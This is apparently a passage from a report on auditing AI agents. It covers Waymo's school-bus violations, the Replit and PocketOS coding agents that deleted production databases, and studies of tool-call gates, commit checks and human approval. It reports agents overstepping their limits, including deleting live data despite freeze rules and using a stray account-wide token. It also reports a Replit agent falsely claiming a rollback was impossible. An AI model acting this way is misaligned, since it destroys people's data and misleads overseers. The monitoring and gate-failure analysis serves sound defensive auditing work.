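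In Tempe, the human supervisor failed to provide a safeguard that the car lacked, whereas the Austin car had already stopped and then drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The preliminary report doesn't establish how much that answer influenced the car's decision. It omits the images the agent saw, the car's own estimate of whether this was a school bus, what the car would have done without a reply, and whether remote agents played a part in the other incidents. The sequence on 12 January is clear, but the general role of remote assistance can't be determined until the NTSB publishes those details.

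The evidence on Waymo's software fix is stronger. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo, a software problem contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then continuing. Waymo issued a recall, which for this kind of fault means a software update. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the update by 17 November 2025. This shows that Waymo finished installing the update, but not that the update worked.

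The update did not end the behaviour. The 12 January case came eight weeks after Waymo had finished the repair, and the NTSB later added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, opened a formal query into whether the recall had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the regulator's statement that most of the incidents happened after the repair was supposedly complete. The query is not a finding that the recall was inadequate, and the causes of the later incidents have not been established. The update may have failed to correct the fault, or it may have corrected one fault and left another cause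 of the same behaviour, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent.

The recall may also have covered too few versions. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, it applied to software released from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of these happened before 20 August, the behaviour predates the recalled software. An auditor would settle this by matching each incident to the software version the car was running.

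Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether the fix made violations rarer. Waymo said in November that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Waymo also claims to be safer around school buses than human drivers. Its chief safety officer said he was confident of this in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and praised the Austin district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. CBS News counts at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars in Austin. Human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo cars, so a fair comparison also requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars have thousands of such encounters every week across the country,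 and it could publish the number of violations per thousand encounters, before and after the update.

### What made the traces possible

The Tempe trace depended on Uber's records of the label and predicted path at each moment, which its engineers kept because they needed them to improve a system under development. With only the sensor readings and brake commands, investigators would have known that the car had detected something and didn't stop, but not why. The records from each stage also shared a timeline precise enough to order events a few tenths of a second apart. However, a slight communication delay left investigators unable to tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

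The NTSB had access because Congress requires it to investigate transport accidents. The agency brings the companies involved into its investigations as parties. Outsiders would struggle to interpret a proprietary log without the engineers who built the system. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the Tempe investigation, lists the three members of the group that examined the driving system: an NTSB investigator as chair, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. In the school bus investigation, the parties are Waymo and the Austin school district, whose buses carry their own cameras.

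The NTSB built its timeline from a data summary and playback that Uber supplied. Investigators checked speed and other vehicle movements against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. But they could not check the labels and predicted paths, the most important part of the trace, in this way because Volvo's recorders held no copy of them. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and the record was damaging to the company. An AI auditor in the same position should still ask for a copy of the original log, taken soon after the event, and for the program that makes it readable.

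Companies have some reason to cooperate with the NTSB, because it does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages over the accident. Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the NTSB has no enforcement authority, although companies typically adopt its recommendations. The regulator, NHTSA, can act on safety defects. It opened its investigation of Waymo because of a press report about a single bus in Atlanta, and two months later, in December 2025, it sent the company a formal demand for information. The document that opened the case, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no incident reported by the manufacturer.

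AI oversight could divide the work the same way, with one body that explains incidents and another that compels repairs. The no-blame rule suits the first body much better than it suits an ordinary audit, because a customer who hires an auditor to check whether a supplier kept its promises will want to use the findings against the supplier if it broke them.

Investigations are also slow. The Tempe report appeared 20 months after the crash, and the NTSB expected the Waymo investigation to take 12 to 14 months. A company may replace the model behind an AI agent several times in that period, so investigators would have to secure the version involved at the start.

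### What does not carry over to language-model agents

The labels in Uber's log directly affected the car's decisions. The prediction software used the label "bicycle" to compute a path, so an investigator who finds the wrong label has found a cause. A language model has no equivalent stage that outputs a short list of labels for the next stage to use. It may write out its reasoning before it makes a tool call, but that text can leave out the factor that determined the choice. The auditor can still record exactly what went into the model and which tool call came out, which is closer to having the car's sensor readings and brake commands without the labels in between.

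Replay is also harder for an agent than for a car. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own test, but the method is sound because the recording fixes what the sensors detected, and physics gives a good estimate of what the car would do after braking. An agent's second step, however, depends on what its first tool call returned. If the replayed agent searches for something different, the record won't contain the result. Many models' outputs are also partly random, so the same input can lead to a different action. The auditor therefore needs to run many replays in a copy of the original environment and estimate the probability of each outcome.

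A collision also leaves evidence that the company doesn't control. It has a definite moment of impact, a damaged car and often a witness, and in Austin the school district owned the cameras. If an agent copies a confidential file to the wrong place, there may be no visible damage, nobody may notice, and the operator's log may be the only record. The NTSB could not investigate such a case because its mandate covers transport. The auditor's access would depend on a contract, another regulator or the company's consent.

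## Instructions in place of enforced limits: deleted production databases

Uber's phone policy worked only if the operator chose to follow it. A rule in an agent's prompt has the same weakness. In two publicly well-documented cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live data although its prompt contained rules about unapproved or destructive changes.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent deleted the production database anyway, including 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196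 company profiles.

According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Replit also kept development and live data in a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The access that let the agent build and test the application therefore also let it delete customer records, which it did after some queries returned nothing. An auditor could have found the problem beforehand, without knowing how well the model follows instructions, by checking which database the agent's credential opened and whether it permitted deletion.

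The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post, which LatestLY reproduces, that he tried a rollback and it worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An auditor should check whether data is recoverable by restoring a copy rather than by asking the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it keeps the agent from accessing live data, but an auditor still has to check the separation in each project. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, the platform automatically creates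 a production database when a user publishes an application that has development data, but users with older databases have to create one from the publishing settings.

### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It found a Railway API token in an unrelated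 file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production data. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Railway confirms the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. It says that the agent used a long-lived token from the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both chief executives as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

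None of the safeguards in either case stopped the deletion:

| Control as claimed | Where it was | Why it did not stop the deletion | What an auditor could have found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: no changes during the freeze | Prompt | No code enforced it | The agent's credential opened the live database and permitted deletion |
| PocketOS: no destructive commands unless the user asks | Prompt | No code enforced it | The rule, as the agent quoted it, covers only git commands |
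| PocketOS: a token for managing web domains | Permission | Railway accepted the token for any operation | The token covered the whole account |
| Railway: 48 hours to undo a deletion | Dashboard | The API skipped the delay | The API documentation described the deletion as permanent |
| Railway: backups of each volume | Backup | They disappeared from the customer's view along with the volume | The documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |

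Press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote that text afterwards, when asked why it had done it, so it is weak evidence of what caused the tool call. An auditor can still compare it with the stored prompt. The rule it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", meaning commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a database violates the spirit of that rule but not its wording. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with his project's configuration, but his article does not reproduce the configuration, so it is unclear whether anyone had told the agent not to delete a volume.

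Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers cannot limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API Reference*, as it stood in January 2026, supports Railway on environments, since it describes a project token that works only in one environment of one project. But it describes no token limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, a production project token might well have permitted the same deletion. In a forum thread opened by mariocodesforfun, another customer had already asked for read-only tokens for use with AI agents.

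The lack of an undo was easier to discover. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same API call and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The API violated complete mediation, as the refund agent's retry worker did, and this flaw can affect people as easily as agents.

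Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now delays the deletion of backups too. It had kept separate offsite copies for disasters, which affected the outcome, but a customer relying on the documentation would not have known whether those copies covered this case. Crane had already restored a three-month-old backup by the time Railway recovered the rest of the data.

### Reviewing what the agent's credentials permit

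A permission review would have exposed most of these gaps if it had covered more than the tools in the harness's configuration. The PocketOS agent could run shell commands on a developer's machine, so any credential it could read there was in effect another tool. The auditor should log in to the account that runs the agent and list every key, token and saved login that account can read. For each one, the auditor should record who issued it, which systems and operations it covers, and when it expires.

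As with the refund agent's payment service, the auditor also works backwards from the effect, listing the accounts and tokens that can delete the production volume and tracing where each token is kept. Reviewing staff permissions is not enough. Railway warns in its documentation that turning on access groups, which restrict the projects people can see, does not change what a workspace token can reach.

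Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens and leaves no token on disk. He writes that it is therefore "not possible for an agent to go rogue". An auditor should treat this as a claimed control that works only if the fixed tools do not permit an unrecoverable deletion and the agent has no other credential within reach. Even with the server in place, PocketOS would have failed the second condition unless someone had removed the old token.

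### A gate before each tool call

Narrow permissions are a coarse control when an agent sometimes has a legitimate need for a dangerous operation. For example, a developer may want the agent to delete test volumes every day but never delete production volumes. A pre-execution gate can tell these calls apart by checking each one, including its arguments, before the harness runs it.

In the test Nian and colleagues report, the Aegis gate blocked all 48 curated attacks. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and checks the call against the operator's rules. If Aegis holds a call for a person to approve, that approval is a separate control with its own weaknesses. The gate's median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is negligible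 and a poor reason to go without a gate.

The perfect score on attacks is much less informative about a case like PocketOS. The set contains only attacks its compilers thought of, so it cannot show how the gate handles an honest mistake. The PocketOS request contained no hostile text and carried a valid token, and its only fault was naming the wrong volume. To stop it, Aegis would probably have needed a rule about volume deletions that somebody had written in advance.

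The 500 benign calls have a similar limitation. They were database reads, file reads, API requests and text processing, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on legitimate deletions and migrations, which a strict gate is most likely to block by mistake. At the measured rate of 1.2%, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would produce about 12 false alarms a day, and possibly many more if it maintained databases.

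*Agent-Sentry*, a gate described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), learns normal patterns of action from past runs and flags departures from them. On public benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful injections, in which hostile text had redirected the agent, and let through 95.1% of benign runs. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Aegis because the tasks differ and a run contains many calls. Still, it is more realistic to plan for a gate that interrupts about one harmless run in twenty and misses about one successful attack in eighteen than for one that misses none.

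Tests of single calls also miss damage that builds up over several. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a gate with 170 rules and detectors for seven kinds of multi-step attack. It acknowledges that its benchmarks score one action at a time and so cannot measure what those detectors contribute. To find out whether a gate would catch an agent that reads a stray token and then uses it, an auditor has to test the whole sequence.

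The gate's position also matters. In the PocketOS case, a gate in Cursor would have had to detect the deletion inside a shell command, while a check in Railway's API would have received the deletion request directly, whichever program sent it. Crane likewise argues in his article that enforcement belongs in the API gateway and the token system, not "in a paragraph of text".

### Whether better models remove the need

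Newer models may well make such mistakes less often. Crane anticipated the objection that these were errors of weak models and will disappear as models improve, and pointed out that he was using what he called the best model the industry sold. This fairly answers anyone who blames him for buying a cheap one, but a single incident can't show how often such models fail.

If a model wrongly deleted something important once in a million tool calls, a platform whose customers' agents made ten million calls a day would still see about ten such deletions daily. Frequency is also only part of the problem, because a more capable agent may be better at finding a way round an obstacle, such as by using a stray token.

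Some deletions come from wrong information rather than poor judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website's database when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation with wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. A better model might have noticed the problem, but it might also have gone ahead with the deletion.

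Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested whether better information would stop agents from proposing unsafe actions. They took 192 unsafe proposals, showed each agent fresh data from an independent source, and let it reconsider once. The agents still proposed an unsafe action in 69.8% of cases. This is evidence against assuming that an agent will correct itself whenever it receives the right facts, but the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

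### Checks that share the same faulty data

A more serious objection is that a gate can be wrong for the same reason as the agent. If a second model had reviewed the PocketOS deletion using the agent's notes, which treated the volume as part of staging, it would probably have approved the deletion. A third model with the same notes would have made the approval look stronger without adding evidence.

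Zheng and colleagues measured this effect at what they call the commit gate, the check between an agent's proposal and a change to the target system. They built 2,880 scenarios from 48 kinds of task, such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure, and injected faults such as out-of-date data. In one example, somebody revokes the approval for a change, but the agent's copy of the data still shows it. Two checks by language models then had to agree before the change went ahead. The first always read data with the same origin as the agent's, and the second varied:

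| Second check | Unsafe proposals that both checks approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, shared data | 74.2% |
| Different model, shared data | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent data | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent data | 22.9% |

Using a different source of data helped far more than using a different model. The gap was widest when the shared data was stale and the independent source usually was not. In that case, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals when both read the shared data, but only 7.3% when one of them read the independent source. When every source was degraded, they still approved 41.4%.

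Even the best combination let through more than a fifth of the unsafe proposals, and it blocked much legitimate work. The system safely completed 27.5% of tasks with that combination, compared with 55.7% with no gate. A second source helps only if the checker understands the evidence. Independent evidence also failed to help in a separate test on questions about financial tables. One checking model rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more unsafe answers with the correct independent table than with the corrupted shared one.

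These results support the objection to gates made of models, but they support it much less for a gate in which the target system checks its own current records. Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds in 216 trials on a real database. In 36 of the trials, another program changed the data between the last check and the agent's action. In those trials, every gate that relied only on models let through the same 12 unsafe actions. Better models could not have prevented this, because the data changed after they had checked it.

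A partial check in the database covered duplicates and technical conditions but not approvals. It let through 16 unsafe actions in those trials when it ran as a separate step beforehand, and nine when it ran inside the transaction that made the change. All nine broke conditions it did not cover. With a full check inside the transaction, no unsafe actions got through in any of the 216 trials, and 81% of tasks were completed safely, about twice as many as with the vote between two models with an independent source. The refund agent's payment service used the same method when it looked up an unused approval and committed the payment in one operation.

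The study used one local database and twelve kinds of task, and the researchers forced the badly timed changes, so it does not show how often such changes occur in practice. Zero unsafe actions in 216 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. But the methods' ranking follows from how they work, and an auditor can test for it in any system. The auditor lists the origin of the data behind each check, counts checks that share an origin as one, and then changes the authoritative record but not the cached copy. A sound gate refuses the action, and the auditor then repeats the test with a change that arrives just after the check has passed.

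A database can check a volume's environment against a rule, but it cannot detect when an engineer with permission to delete production volumes has picked the wrong one. That was the mistake in the forum post of 13 April, and neither a narrower token nor a full check inside the transaction would necessarily have caught it. A delayed deletion would have given the customer two days to notice. The auditor should therefore test the undo as a separate control, by deleting a volume in a test project through every interface that permits it, including the API, and restoring it with its backups.

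## Human approval that does not govern the action

Several of the safeguards described so far, such as the refund system's approval step, leave the final decision to a person. They work only if the person examines the request before deciding and the software then follows the decision. An auditor can test each condition separately, and recent studies have found failures in both.

### What an approval obliges the system to do

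*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines two obligations that a person's decision creates. *Refusal safety* means that a refused effect never happens after the refusal, even if the system then reverses it. *Authorisation completeness* means that the system finishes every approved action that is still possible and whose conditions still hold. The second obligation has a time limit, because otherwise an agent could postpone an approved task forever without breaching the obligation.

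Auditors tend to concentrate on refusals, but a system that did nothing would have perfect refusal safety. Deng and colleagues ran such a system as a baseline. It prevented all 100 refused effects and completed none of 100 approved actions, while a system that always acted did the reverse. Failing to complete an approved action can also do harm. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a military officer approves the cancellation of two strikes, and the agent cancels one and asks again about the other, which remains active.

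One reply can require one action and forbid another. If an employee approves refund A and rejects refund B, the system must pay A but not B. The agent may be justified in asking again if circumstances change, for example if an exchange turns out to cost more than the customer expected. Deng and colleagues still count the original approval as unfinished in that case, but they record separately whether the new question was justified.

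### Approve and Reject from the same starting point

The researchers run the system twice from the point where it proposes a particular action, once with Approve and once with Reject. If the effect appears only after Approve, it depended on the decision. Both runs are needed because a system that ignores the answer could still pass the Approve test, and one with a broken payment tool could still pass the Reject test. The refund auditor sent a valid £201 payment alongside the forbidden ones for the same reason.

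Deng and colleagues determined the result from the business state (the orders, payments and other records that the tools change) because an agent's closing message can be wrong, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback. Whenever an approved effect was missing, they carried out the action on a copy of the state to confirm that it had still been possible.

Language models also labeled the failures, and their labels show why a model's reading of a transcript would have been a weak substitute. Agreement between pairs of models on what the workflows were doing ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 in kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

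### Approvals that the model forgets

The model tests used 100 checkpoints built on τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. The three models completed 293 of 300 approved cases, with 96 of 100 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and all 100 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of the 300 refused actions took effect.

In one failure, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. In another, it confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In a third, the exchange with a price difference, asking again was arguably right. So although seven approvals were left unfinished, somewhat fewer were clear mistakes.

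Deng and colleagues then ran 3,300 more episodes with approvals only, and 68 remained unfinished. Restating exactly what the user had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol from 142 to 150 completions out of 150 on a matched set of 30 tasks, but the whole gain came from three tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same restatement made two tasks fully reliable and three others less reliable. Restating the approval may help diagnose a fault, but there is little reason yet to treat it as a general fix.

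All 72 refusals also held when the researchers added urgent shipping deadlines, reminders of the business goal and earlier consents that no longer applied. All 72 matching approvals went through.

### Approvals that the harness loses

The harness can lose an approval even when the model handles it correctly. To isolate the harness's effect, Deng and colleagues varied how it handled the reply while keeping the model's proposals, the person's decisions and the business records fixed.

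In each of three tasks run with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the model proposed two cancellations in parallel. When both approvals arrived in one combined reply, the harness carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models tested. When the approvals arrived as separate replies, it carried out both. An auditor who looked only at the approval records would find two requests and two approvals, and no sign that a cancellation had been missed.

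CrewAI, another framework, recorded the person's answer, but after some pauses in workflows with branches it never rescheduled the approved step. Of 672 approved effects, 336 never happened, and none of the 672 refused effects occurred. The proportion of exactly half probably reflects the mix of test conditions, so it is not an estimate of how often CrewAI loses approvals in ordinary use. After the researchers repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved effects occurred.

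The failures in a third framework, Agno, are more worrying because money moved when it shouldn't have. A person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway, in all four such runs with each model. In another test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message, again in four runs with each model. A model that respects every refusal can't prevent this, because the harness is acting on an old decision. A check at the moment of payment, like the refund agent's, could catch the lapsed condition if it covered the reserve as well as the approval.

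The same kind of replay lost no approved actions in two other frameworks, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph. The faults are therefore specific to certain frameworks and versions, so an auditor has to test the framework and version the organisation runs.

### Workflows that act after Reject

The last set of tests did not involve a model's judgement. People use n8n to join applications into automated workflows, and many publish their workflows. Deng and colleagues selected 100 of 5,606 public workflows, each with an approval path they could interpret, and 59 of these allowed a usable comparison of what happened after Approve and after Reject. After Reject, 55 workflows stopped and four still carried out the action that required approval.

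Three of the four never checked which button the person had pressed. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post either way. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing the word to "Pending" fixed it.

All four passed a check that a human gate was present. They might well pass the vertex-cut test too, since it shows only that work passes through the person, not that the person's answer changes anything. The quickest way to find out whether the answer matters is to press Reject in a test copy and look for the effect.

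When a decision and its effect disagree, the auditor can find the faulty layer by comparing the records in order and stopping at the first one that departs from the decision:

| First departure from the decision | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call for an approved action | The model's handling of the conversation | GPT-6.1-Sol asked again about the second order |
| A tool call that the harness never ran | The harness's scheduling | ADK's combined replies, CrewAI after a pause |
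| A tool call that ran on an outdated approval | The harness's handling of changed decisions | Agno's withdrawn transfer |
| An effect after Reject | The workflow's branches and the values they write | The four n8n workflows |

### What zero failures prove

To judge what a result of no refused effects in 100 tries can rule out, Deng and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of true rates that fit an observed one. It keeps every true rate *p* that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. If *n* trials produce no failures, the observed rate is zero, and the condition becomes

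p ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives

p ≤ z² / (n + z²)

At the 95% level, *z* is 1.96 and *z*² is about 3.84. For *n* = 100 the upper bound is 3.84 / 103.84, or 3.7%. (The 6% given earlier for Aegis's 48 attacks comes from a one-sided calculation, which would give 3.0% here.)

If staff at a retailer refuse 1,000 payments a month, a true failure rate of 3.7% means 37 of them go out anyway. Getting the upper bound on that rate below 1% takes 381 trials without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,840. Reading the code that stops a refused payment is usually a better use of the auditor's time.

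The 300 clean runs do not support a pooled bound of 1.3%, because all three models faced the same 100 cases and the runs are not independent. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of real use, but Deng and colleagues wrote the checkpoints themselves and aimed them at risky situations. They chose workflows they could interpret and dropped 41 of the 100. CrewAI's 672 approvals repeat just 42 proposals under different conditions.

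For these reasons the study, which is a preprint, cannot show how common any of these failures is, and its authors don't claim otherwise. It is much better evidence that the failures exist, because a single replay in which a post is published despite a Reject is enough to show that the workflow ignores the answer.

### Whether anybody reads the request

So far we have assumed that the person's decision is good. The evidence on this is less reassuring than the evidence on refused effects.

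Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The article also describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

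Anthropic was announcing an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to want the comparison to favour software. The testers were probably also less careful because they worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk. The test setting doesn't easily explain why they got worse during the session, although the people who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

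Human reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions through. Only 35% let the agent read private messages, but 88% let it phone the airport.

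The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is large, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants read just 18 short, plain-language descriptions, more than a third of which were bad. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Most real approval queues are closer to Anthropic's test, which is harder for a human reviewer.

### What the prompt shows and how long people take

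Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. That is too short when the reason to refuse arose several steps earlier in the agent's work, though it may be enough to judge a $25 lounge pass.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests of that kind. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Eighty volunteers, divided among four designs of prompt, made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests:

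| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

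Showing people more information substantially reduced unsafe approvals and slightly increased wrongful refusals. The last design's advantage over the plain log is uncertain because the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half of all requests were unsafe.

An auditor can use these times as a rough check. If employees approve complicated requests in three seconds, they can't be reading them. A long interval doesn't show that they read the request, because it may just have sat in a queue.

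*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that pattern in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. As the 400 reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the early and late halves of their reviews, and their comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which an auditor might take for growing care if they looked at it alone. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

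Visible effort, such as a log full of clicks and scrolling, is not a reliable sign of careful review either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, clicks and heart signals of 36 people checking a coding agent's work. When a defect produced no visible failure, people often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it.

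### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Many approval screens also make refusing harder than approving, because approving takes one click and refusing means writing an explanation or redoing the work.

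The size of the bias varies by task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, found it in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure worsened its effects but did not make it more frequent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation made them more inclined to accept, even when their overall accuracy stayed the same. An auditor should therefore check whether the approval screen recommends an answer, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, since a single accuracy score can hide the shift.

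### Actions that nobody was asked about

Approval records also leave out every action taken without a prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts. A common response is to switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

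*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action's effect.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review the code itself, the figure was 61%, so a company can't cite strict code review as evidence that somebody is watching the agent's actions. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% compared with 43%). This may be partly because heavy users both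 hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code allow automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have probably replaced approval with monitoring. An auditor would need a record of interruptions to distinguish them from users who turned off prompts and stopped supervising.

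### Records that test the reviewer

Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do. For most of the others, nobody could later establish whether a person reviewed a given action, and the verdict would be "undecidable". To make the question answerable, an organisation needs to keep these records for each decision:

- the exact text and arguments on the reviewer's screen, with anything the reviewer opened for more detail
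- the time the request appeared on the screen, as well as the time it joined the queue and the time of the decision
- the reviewer's identity, the answer, and how many requests that person had already handled in the session
- the standing rules in force, including any that let actions run without a prompt
- the tool call that ran and the change it made to the business state

An auditor can look for approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the request, long unbroken runs of approvals, and reviewers who refuse requests less often as the day goes on. Yu and colleagues recommend sending long runs to a second reviewer. None of these patterns proves that a reviewer was careless, since 200 requests approved in a row may all have deserved approval. To determine whether the reviewer was careless, the auditor needs requests whose right answer is known.

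The retailer's auditor could plant 40 faulty refund requests over a month, such as refunds larger than the price of the order, with the payment service set to block them whatever the employee decides. Staff should know that tests take place but not which requests are tests. If the employees miss 10 of the 40, their miss rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 40%. If they miss none, the earlier formula gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3.84 / 43.84, or 8.8%. The planted requests have to be rare among the ordinary ones, or employees will expect them and check more carefully than usual.

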